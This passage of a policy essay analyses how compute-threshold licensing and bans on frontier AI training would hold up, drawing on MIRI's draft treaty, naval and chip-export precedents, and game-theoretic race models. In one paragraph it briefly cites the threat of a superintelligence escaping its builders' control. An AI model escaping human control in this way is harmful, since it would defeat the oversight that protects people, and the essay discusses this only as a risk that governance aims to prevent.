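Capability tests will be less reliable than compute records if the tests can't keep up with the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

The auditors also need power and independence. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft American bill that would license auditors and require frontier developers to hire one. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophe were adequate and recommend changes, but they couldn't force the company to make them. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may choose a lenient one. A licensing authority could solve both problems by assigning the auditors and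 making the renewal of a developer's license depend on their findings.

None of these American auditors could tell whether a Chinese company was slowing down. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement with China would probably be necessary. China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A domestic licence could still slow American companies relative to one another, but the government would face growing pressure to loosen the limit as China caught up.

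### Lobbying to loosen the limit

A licence holder that can't break a limit without being caught may try to get it loosened. A company that has fallen behind wants room to catch up, and one with many unused discoveries wants to use them. The leader, however, may prefer a strict limit that keeps others from overtaking it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for pacing.

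A ban on individual exemptions would remove much of the reason to lobby. In the two-company example, a company gains 20 if the regulator excuses it alone from the tests. If the regulator excuses both, each company loses the 10 it gained from testing. Licence holders would therefore have good reason to defend a common rule against one another's requests. The ban works less well if an unlicensed foreign company is taking their customers, because all the holders could then profit from a looser limit and would lobby together. A small group of holders could organise such a campaign more easily than a large one.

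The regulator can also set the conditions for loosening a limit in advance. Suppose it lets companies take the next step once independent evaluators confirm that a particular monitoring method works. A company then gains more by developing the method than by lobbying. It may still lobby over what counts as success, so the regulator should publish the test and the evaluators' findings.

State laws and the courts can still constrain a company that persuades the federal regulator to relax a rule. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas, and says that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect companies from liability for harm. These measures would be a useful defence against lobbying, but they would do little about a risk so large that nobody could pay the damages.

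Governments find it hardest to control a company they depend on. If the armed forces rely on its models, officials may overlook a breach or relax the limit instead of revoking its licence. The p in the deterrence condition then has to be the chance that the company is both caught and punished, which may be close to zero even if inspectors detect every breach. A smaller penalty would be more believable, such as cutting the company's research compute by a fifth for a year while letting its existing models keep running.

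## How a ban moves competition to thresholds and loopholes

A ban on the top tier leaves no licence holder to lobby for a looser limit, but some of the money and talent it frees will go into work that is still legal or isn't measured. Developers can work just below the threshold, move abroad, get more capability from the compute they may still use, put more effort into a stage of development that the rule doesn't count, or describe general-purpose work as something the rule allows. A government might even break the rule outright by starting a secret project.

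Whether displacement cancels the benefit of a ban depends on how much effort moves and how dangerous the new work is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that developers spend 100 a year on top-tier AI. After a ban, they move 50 of it to lawful substitutes, where each unit of spending creates 40% as much danger as before. The remaining danger is 20% of the original, even though half the money is still in AI. With half the money moving, the ban would increase the danger only if the substitutes were more than twice as dangerous per unit of spending as the work they replaced.

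That could happen if the substitute is a riskier method. Kaplan fears reinforcement learning would be one if a rule limited only pretraining. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic's models practise in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence suggests that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would keep its restrictions until researchers had solved the main safety problems, which might take decades. Its rules would depend on how much compute is used in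 training.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report of code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only, possible monitoring and pauses |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from specific exceptions |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

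Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the agreement is a licensing scheme with an unusually strict regulator. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, let a developer go ahead if the international agency didn't respond within 30 days or ask for more time. In the later version, either the American or the Chinese inspectors can refuse a run, so each country could use safety reviews to hold back the other's companies. Some of the competition that the ban removes from the top tier could reappear as disputes over approvals in the licensed tier.

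Owners would have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility, where inspectors could check its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size, which could remain undeclared, would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24.

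Much of the draft is meant to keep competition from moving to whatever the limits don't cover. Its definition of training includes reinforcement learning, so developers couldn't escape the limit by shifting effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The lower cap for older models would stop developers from putting a large new training run into a model that was legal when they built it. The first version measured clusters only by processing speed. The later version also counts memory, to make it harder to spread a prohibited run across many small clusters.

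Definitions cause more trouble. Scher and colleagues worry that a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to develop other kinds of AI that didn't meet the definition. Their own definition of AI is so broad that they admit it may need changes to exclude spellcheckers. The coalition could also allow runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as self-driving cars and medical technology. These exceptions would save valuable work but give applicants a reason to describe a general model as a medical one. Inspectors would then have to judge what the model could do, a judgement that a compute threshold was meant to avoid.

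The training limits also don't count the compute used to run a finished model. Some models answer better if they can reason for longer, so a developer can gain capability without more training. Inspectors could monitor the declared chips, but it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research.

The threshold is low partly to leave room for such gains. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need, and calls the choice of 10^24 FLOP a gamble. DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that much compute to train. Training a model at the threshold would cost about a million dollars, whereas Belfield expected a frontier run to cost billions. Thousands of companies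 and universities could afford a run at the threshold, so inspectors might have to watch far more developers than the five to ten Belfield had in mind, but none of those developers could get ahead by spending a billion dollars on training.

### How long the line would hold

As algorithms and data improve, a fixed threshold gradually permits more capable models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and on the quality of its algorithms and data, b:

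C = k·ln F + b.

They found k by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a training run at the threshold will match one that needs R times as much compute today after ln R / ln g years. For a 10^24 FLOP run to match a 10^26 FLOP run, R is 100, so it would take about 2.6 years if g is 6.

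Other estimates of g differ widely. An older one, based on pretraining from 2012 to 2023, was about 3. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and put the rate of catching up with an existing capability at 16 to 60. A commenter on the paper objected that some of the models, such as Grok 3, had used a lot of compute to make up for poor algorithms, so they were unusually easy to catch up with. The table also includes a rate of 2, an assumption about what strict limits on research might achieve.

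| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Years until 10^24 FLOP matches 10^26 | Years until 10^22 FLOP matches 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Assumption | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 3-fold | Older estimate | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Supporters of the agreement should worry more about the last column than the one before it. Inspectors would review a run just below 10^24 FLOP and check its techniques, but a run below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval, and 16 chips can finish it in a week. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, a run that small could match today's 10^26 FLOP runs in about five years, unless the limits on research slowed that progress.

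These dates are roughly when new lawful models would start to overtake existing ones, which the agreement lets people keep using even if they were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Until then, competition at the threshold would mostly produce systems weaker than those already in use.

Kaplan's disclosure that most of the 2026 Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP suggested that the gap was smaller than many people had thought. If one of them used 2×10^25, a 10^24 run would match it after 1.7 years at the sixfold rate, or 4.3 years at the twofold rate. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another forum member replied that "most" means the strongest models could have used more, perhaps 3×10^26, and that everything depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need.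 At 3×10^26, the gap would take 3.2 years to close at the sixfold rate.

The agreement would also lose some of its margin before it took effect, which MIRI imagines happening one to two years after the proposal. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, a 10^24 FLOP training run would by then achieve what takes 6 to 36 times as much compute today.

There are good reasons to doubt that efficiency would keep improving at the old rate under a ban. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mostly because they had so few models to estimate k from. Past improvements may also have depended on ever larger training runs. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 91% of the efficiency gains at the largest scale considered to two innovations, the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and a better balance between a model's size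 and the amount of data. Both helped more as runs got bigger, so they might have looked less impressive under a ban on bigger runs.

It is unclear whether compute also limits the research itself. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the argument suggestive but the evidence shaky, and says automated researchers might find a way around a compute shortage. Even if Ho and colleagues' central estimate is right, a freeze on training compute would have some effect. Frontier capability had been rising by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and better algorithms alone would have raised it by about 0.3, so slightly more than half of the progress would have continued.

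Efficiency can also jump suddenly, which an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. At the twofold rate, one discovery of that size would use up almost three years of the agreement's margin at once.

### The 10,000-ton cruiser

Navies faced a similar threshold in the 1920s. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each and Japan 315,000, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It also stopped most new construction of these ships for ten years. The treaty limited each cruiser, a smaller and faster type of ship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it didn't limit how many cruisers a country could build.

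Most of the cruisers Britain built during the First World War weighed roughly 3,500 to 5,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. After the treaty, all five countries built cruisers at or near the 10,000-ton limit with 8-inch guns, because any country that built smaller ones risked meeting a more powerful enemy. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to limit the number of cruisers, and in 1929 the American Congress authorised 15 more.

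The London Naval Treaty of 1930 allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and defined a heavy cruiser as one with guns larger than 6.1 inches. Japan then designed the Mogami class with fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches, but made sure it could later replace them with 8-inch guns, and did so after the treaties expired. The Americans responded with light cruisers that carried fifteen 6-inch guns, and the British with ships that carried twelve.

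Navies did compete over cruisers, but on a smaller scale than in the race the treaty had stopped. A cruiser at the limit weighed less than a third as much as a 35,000-ton battleship, and as Scher and colleagues note, the treaty made the naval powers scrap dozens of their largest ships. Some of the cruisers would probably have been built anyway, because Britain needed them to protect trade routes and the United States had few modern ones.

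The treaty also let countries convert some of their unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, and the United States and Japan each completed two. Carriers seemed less important than battleships in 1922, but they mattered more in the Pacific war. Two of the six Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 had begun as ships that the treaty would otherwise have made Japan scrap. A ban on large AI training runs could likewise push talented people towards a method that nobody yet considers dangerous. The carriers are a stronger argument than the cruisers against trusting any single measure, because an inspector can at least see a cruiser getting close to the limit.

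### Chips just below the export limit

The same behaviour appeared much faster under American controls on AI chips. In October 2022 the US government began requiring a licence to sell China chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within about a month the company was offering the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a similar version of the more powerful H100, called the H800.

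The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which was close to the frontier when it came out. Training took about 3×10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that reduced the delays caused by the H800's slower connections.

In October 2023 the government dropped its limit on how fast chips exchange data and relied on processing performance, measured partly relative to chip size. One of the new limits was a score of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, which was 1.3% below that limit, while the H100 scored 15,824. But the H20 could move data to and from its memory faster than the H100, which made it useful for running models. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20 too.

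Each new rule covered the chip that Nvidia had designed around the previous rule, but only after 12 months in the first case and 18 in the second. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls about 15-fold in 18 months. A treaty body that took that long to respond could lose much of its safety margin.

Still, the second limit did much more than the first. The A800 kept all of the A100's processing speed, whereas the H20 had about 15% of the H100's score. Nvidia stayed in the Chinese market by selling a chip that was much worse for training, which is largely what the government wanted. A limit can work even when companies design right up to it, provided it measures the right thing and is set at the right level.

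The chip controls were also a form of licensing. Nvidia could apply to sell the stronger chips, but officials would presume against approval, so the company faced something close to a ban and designed weaker chips that needed no licence. American policy changed in August 2025, when Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for licences. In December, President Trump said the company could sell the much stronger H200 there for a 25% share. Once a company can get permission to sell its better product at a known price, it has less reason to spend money on a weaker one that needs no permission.

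### Lowering the line and covering research

As algorithms improve, a treaty body can lower the threshold to keep prohibiting whatever a 10^24 FLOP run could achieve on the first day. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, the threshold would have to fall to 1.7×10^23 FLOP after one year, 2.8×10^22 after two and 4.6×10^21 after three. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could finish that last run in less than four days. If efficiency only doubled each year, the threshold would still be 1.25×10^23 FLOP after three years, and a run of that size would take the same chips about three months. The body could lower the threshold more slowly if 10^24 FLOP was well below the dangerous level to begin with, but nobody can be sure that it is.

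Under MIRI's agreement, the head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would need the approval of both the United States and China to last beyond 30 days. This process is much quicker than the eight years between the two naval treaties, though either country could block a change that hurt its own companies.

Lowering a compute threshold is politically difficult even when nobody proposes a ban. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has supported a regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026, compared with 10^26 in California's law. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the lower figure would probably affect the company more than most of its competitors because Anthropic's training is more efficient. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that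 David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a 10^25 threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. Under a ban, smaller developers above the threshold would have to stop their work, so opposition would probably be stronger.

Falling costs would make inspection harder too. Chips also get about 1.3-fold cheaper each year for the same performance, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Inspectors who want to detect a given capability must therefore either monitor more of the world's chips each year or monitor most of them from the start. Eventually ordinary consumer computers could be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

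They propose slowing the improvement itself. The agreement would restrict research on more efficient training, training across many sites and better AI chips, while leaving most work on specific applications alone. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to make a compute limit last. One precedent is an American law of 1946 that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it.

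The plan is more plausible because relatively few people are involved. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, with perhaps only hundreds critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The coalition could also pay former AI developers to do safer research. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and an idea for a better algorithm doesn't need a data centre or leave a trace that satellites can see. Even if inspectors found most illicit projects, a good idea from one they missed could spread to everyone.

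AI makes these controls harder to maintain. MIRI warned that limits on research would be harder to verify if many people had models that could do AI research. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the leading companies' research, and MIRI's agreement would leave existing models in use. Monitoring a few thousand scientists would then achieve less, and inspectors would also have to know what the models were working on. Achieving the twofold rate in the table would therefore take a lot of effort under the agreement, and that rate shouldn't be the default forecast.

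Competition below the threshold may still be slower and less dangerous than competition without one. Developers would have to wait for efficiency to improve, whereas now they can also add compute. Inspectors would see many of the medium-sized training runs and could notice if models were becoming more capable than expected. If the threshold gave safety researchers four extra years, they could use that time even if the threshold eventually failed.

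### Countries outside the agreement

A ban by one country would move the race abroad fairly quickly. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Reaching the frontier isn't the same as reaching superintelligence, but a country that had stopped would find it hard to let another take the lead.

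MIRI also expects some subtler effects. Members could secretly move research to countries outside the agreement. A few emigrating experts could greatly help a small programme. Foreign companies with no compliance costs could undercut companies in member countries, which would then lobby their governments to stay out of the agreement. Partial membership could therefore slow the most cautious developers and let the least cautious get ahead.

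Chips are the main obstacle to all this. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A coalition that included the United States, China and their main partners could refuse to sell to anyone else. Chips in countries outside the coalition would wear out and become obsolete. Members would also ban imports of AI services from those countries and make it illegal for their own citizens to help with prohibited research anywhere. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing power.

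This plan is convincing if the coalition includes China, but much less so otherwise, because China is building its own supply chain. MIRI also thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage in compute. That may be right, since such a country couldn't run many experiments. But if efficiency improved sixfold a year, the 10,000-fold advantage in the table's last column would disappear in about five years.

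### How much of this is specific to a ban

Much of this displacement would happen with any threshold, even one that bans nothing above it. France long applied many extra labour rules to companies with 50 or more employees, and an unusually large number of companies had 49. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first compute threshold that a government introduced was in President Biden's executive order, which did not ban anything either. Better algorithms weaken a licensing threshold just as they weaken a ban, because they gradually let developers without a licence build systems that once required one.

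A developer will pay more to stay below the threshold under a ban than under licensing. Suppose that a large training run is worth 100 more to a company than the best run it can do without permission, and that getting and keeping a licence costs 20 in tests, delays and inspections. Under licensing, the company will try only workarounds that cost less than 20, but under a ban it will try any that cost less than 100. A ban therefore adds the workarounds that cost between 20 and 100, such as moving a research team abroad or developing an entirely new training method.

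Licensing has this advantage only for companies that can get a licence. If ten companies want one and the regulator issues four, the other six are in the same position as under a ban. They also have to compete with four licensed rivals whose models are much better, so they may try harder to find a workaround or may give up. Nvidia's chips for China show how a company behaves when it can apply for permission but doesn't expect to get it. An open licence with moderate costs should therefore produce the least displacement, while a scarce or exclusive licence could produce nearly as much as a ban.

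A ban also gives companies more reason to compete for small improvements below the capability threshold. Under licensing, customers can buy a licensed model that is better than the best unlicensed one, but under a ban the best model below the threshold may be the best new model that anyone can sell. This competition is mostly ordinary business if the threshold is far below the level at which models become dangerous. If the threshold is close to that level, each small improvement matters, and the companies making them may be less closely supervised than licence holders would be.

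On the other hand, if everyone obeys the ban, a company just below the threshold needn't fear that a licensed rival is about to build something far more powerful. Less investment in enormous training clusters would probably also leave less money for competition at the threshold or through loopholes.

A regulator loses information when it bans the top tier. Inspectors at a licensed company can see its new algorithms before anyone else uses them, and can lower the threshold in time. After a ban, the company's researchers may have nowhere lawful to test their ideas at scale, and good reason to keep quiet about them. MIRI's licensed band between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP recovers a little of this information, because inspectors can follow medium-sized runs. But those runs are allowed to use only approved techniques, so a developer with a better method would have to hide it from the inspectors or test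 it below 10^22 FLOP, where nobody would be checking.

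## When states would rather hold back than race

A ban is much easier to enforce if the states that sign it would rather keep it than break it. Critics doubt that they would, because each state seems to do better by racing, whatever the other does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interest. They don't claim that self-interest is enough, since a moratorium could still fail if nobody could verify it. Two of the researchers, including Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban.

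### Four outcomes for two states

In the model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W ranges from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states, so C is the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win.

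In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that wins after pausing has none. They base the 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The surveys support a risk of roughly that size, but not the assumption that pausing would reduce it to zero. Both states pause temporarily to make their work as safe as possible, and one still wins in the end, so the model describes a conditional ban better than a permanent one.

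If two equally capable states think a catastrophe would do little harm, both race. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption. If the states think the harm would be greater, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race (Trust). If they think it would be greater still, both pause regardless of what they expect the other to do (Safe Harmony). The table applies Roussel and colleagues' formulas to equally capable states. Uncertainty, σ, measures how unpredictable the winner is.

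| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

A pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains less of an advantage, because losing matters less. More uncertainty also helps. Roussel and colleagues describe this uncertainty as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas it represents only how hard the winner is to predict. When the winner is harder to predict, cutting safety does less to improve a state's chances of winning, so the state has less reason to take the risk.

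The fourth outcome, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead of the other. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both follow the same policy. By the same formulas, both race if C is below 1.35 and both pause if it is above 3.56. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The laggard needs a higher C to pause than either of two equal states would, but once C is that high, neither state needs to trust the other.

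A laggard in this model becomes more willing to race the further behind it is, because it would probably lose anyway. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, gives the opposite result for weak laggards and for rivals that are only moderately hostile. In that model, the laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. The two models therefore differ on how much a licensed leader should fear a weak outsider.

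Governments act on the C they perceive. Roussel and colleagues think it is rising, and cite opinion polls, open letters, Biden's executive order and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that more people take the danger seriously, but the order has since been rescinded, and we can't infer from public worry how a government would weigh extinction against defeat. The evidence therefore doesn't show that either Washington or Beijing has crossed the threshold for holding back.

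### Adding a licence

States could also continue development with more attention to safety, but Roussel and colleagues leave this third option for future work. They suspect it would be rational only in a narrow "Goldilocks-zone". The simplified example below uses their payoffs to compare a pause with a licence, though the example itself is not theirs.

Two equal states have an agreement. If both keep it, each has an even chance of winning. If one secretly races, it always wins, but with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that keeps a mutual pause expects 1 − W/2, and a lone racer expects 0.85 − 0.15C. The pause therefore holds if

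C > (W/2 − 0.15)/0.15.

With W = 1, C must exceed 2.33. Roussel and colleagues' own threshold approaches the same number as uncertainty falls to zero.

Now suppose the agreement is a licence that lets both states continue under supervision and cuts the risk to 5%. Each licence holder expects 0.95(1 − W/2) − 0.05C, so the licence holds if

C > 4.75W − 1.

With W = 1, the licence holds only if C exceeds 3.75, so it is harder to sustain than the pause. Breaking the pause raises the risk of catastrophe by 15 percentage points, but breaking the licence raises it by only 10, because the risk under the licence is already 5%. A state that breaks the licence also gives up less, since a licensed race is worth less than a perfectly safe one.

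| Risk when both keep the agreement | C needed if W = 1 | C needed if W = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (pause) | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 2.54 | 0.77 |
| 5% | 3.75 | 1.38 |
| 10% | 8 | 3.5 |

A licence that removes nearly all the risk is almost as stable as a pause, while one that removes only a third of it is very fragile. Even a licence that removes just 10% of the risk would leave both states better off than an open race, but each would be strongly tempted to cheat.

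Sharing by licence holders could reverse the comparison if it lowered W from 1 to below about 0.70. At 0.5, for example, C would only have to exceed 1.375, compared with 2.33 for a pause without sharing. States that pause could make their pause even more stable by promising to share later, but they would have nothing to share yet. Licence holders could start sharing at once, which might make their promises easier to believe.

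The kind of sharing matters too. If the winner handed a quarter of its prize to the loser, the threshold would stay at 3.75, because each state would still expect half the prize before it knew who would win. The exception is if the states were averse to risk and so valued the insurance. Otherwise, sharing lowers the threshold only if it helps the loser more than it hurts the winner. Sharing a new medicine does this, because both countries can use it, and so does a believable promise not to use AI against the loser. *The IAEA Solution* models a similar bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Neither side needs an outside enforcer as long as both prefer the bargain to a race.

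### What the example omits

The example leaves out the harm a pause would do by delaying cures and economic growth. If W is 1 and the licence leaves a 5% risk, the delay would have to reduce the pause's value by more than 42.5% before the licence became easier to sustain. A pause of a few years probably wouldn't reduce it that much, but one lasting decades might, especially for leaders who expected to be dead or out of office before it ended.

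The example also has only two states. With five equal states and W = 1, a state that keeps the agreement has a one-in-five chance of winning, and the threshold rises from 2.33 to 4.33 for a pause and from 3.75 to 6.6 for a licence. Closing the top tier to most states would limit the number of licence holders, but the excluded states would have even less to lose by racing.

The most important omission is detection. Suppose that with probability q the other state discovers the cheat in time to join the race on equal terms. The pause then holds if C > (3.33 − 2.83q)W − 1, and the licence if C > (4.75 − 4.25q)W − 1. With W = 1, raising q from 0 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 2.33 to 0.92 for the pause and from 3.75 to 1.63 for the licence. A licence without sharing is therefore more stable with this chance of detection than a pause that nobody monitors.

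A licence with a 5% risk is exactly as stable as a pause if its inspectors miss a third fewer cheats, for example 40% of them when inspectors under a pause would miss 60%. That seems achievable if licensing puts inspectors inside the leading projects. But inspection is simpler under a pause, because any large training run is a violation, whereas licensing inspectors have to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones. Which effect is larger depends on the technology and on how much access each agreement gives inspectors.

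### How much trust a pause needs

Mutual racing remains stable throughout the example. If a state is certain its rival is racing, pausing only guarantees defeat, so even states that would both prefer to pause can end up racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a state has no reason to race if it knows its rival will hold back.

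In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability t, holding back is worth 10t and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), so holding back is better whenever t is above one ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. But the threshold depends heavily on the value of 10 assigned to mutual restraint. If that value were only 3, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back.

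People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption for the sake of argument and conclude that it makes mutual restraint very valuable, because racing would be dangerous in three ways. A rival that shared the assumption might attack the data centres before the project was finished. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, whoever commanded it could probably overpower the country's own courts and legislature.

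They also describe a case in which a state would go ahead anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision, even if the United States still considered the two outcomes equally bad.

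Models in which rivals can adjust their speed over time give similar results. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that risk a disaster whenever the leader gets too far ahead of safety research. The firms race if the risk is low, pace themselves if it is high, and may do either in between. This matches the pattern for equal states in Roussel and colleagues' model, which is reassuring because the two models make quite different assumptions. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain. Hidden progress makes it harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

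### A pause that gets harder to police

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two countries could keep a pause going. In the model, a country can safely pause only if it has time to respond after discovering that the other has secretly continued. That time shrinks as the pause goes on because both countries keep adding chips. A country that starts cheating two years into the pause has much more computing power than one that starts on the first day, so it takes less time to surpass the most capable AI built before the pause.

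Gan starts with a follower six months behind the leader. If the leader stopped at the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it could no longer copy new advances. If the leader stopped after two years, the follower would need only 5.74 months. A shorter catch-up time gives less warning, so it requires more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, and monitoring costs as much as the countries gain from cooperating.

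If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the countries would have no reason to begin one. Verified safety research by both sides would extend the pause from the original 18.9 months to 25.5. These figures describe a scenario and aren't a forecast, but they give reason to doubt that a five-year pause, such as the one in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, would last. An agreement that also limited the supply of new chips should last longer. Licensing would face the same problem if licence holders kept building data centres.

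If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Countries with equal computing power may therefore find a pause easier to negotiate but harder to police.

### What rivals should know about each other

Inspections build trust by giving rivals information, but some information can make them race harder. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and its safety level is between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Enmity between the teams works like W in Roussel and colleagues' later model. A disaster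 is worth 0 to everyone, which corresponds to C = 0, so the teams have much less reason for caution than the states in that model.

The table uses their formulas to show the risk of disaster when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, know only their own, or know everyone's.

| Case | Know nothing | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
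| Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result, whereas a team that knows it is weak has good reason to take the risk. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a small lead cuts safety just enough to stop the second team from overtaking it, while a leader with a large lead can be careful. In the last row, where the teams are less hostile and capability matters less, the race is safer when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own.

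*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* also finds that revealing capabilities makes rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but more if they learn that they are close. The United States and China would be in the more dangerous position if they learned that they were only weeks apart.

This seems to count against proposals such as *The Closing Window* (2026), which recommends that the two countries tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. The conflict arises partly because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose a safety level once and can't make an agreement, so they can only use information to compete. States that have agreed to pause also use information to check that their rival has stopped, and *The Closing Window* expects sharing to prepare the way for verification.

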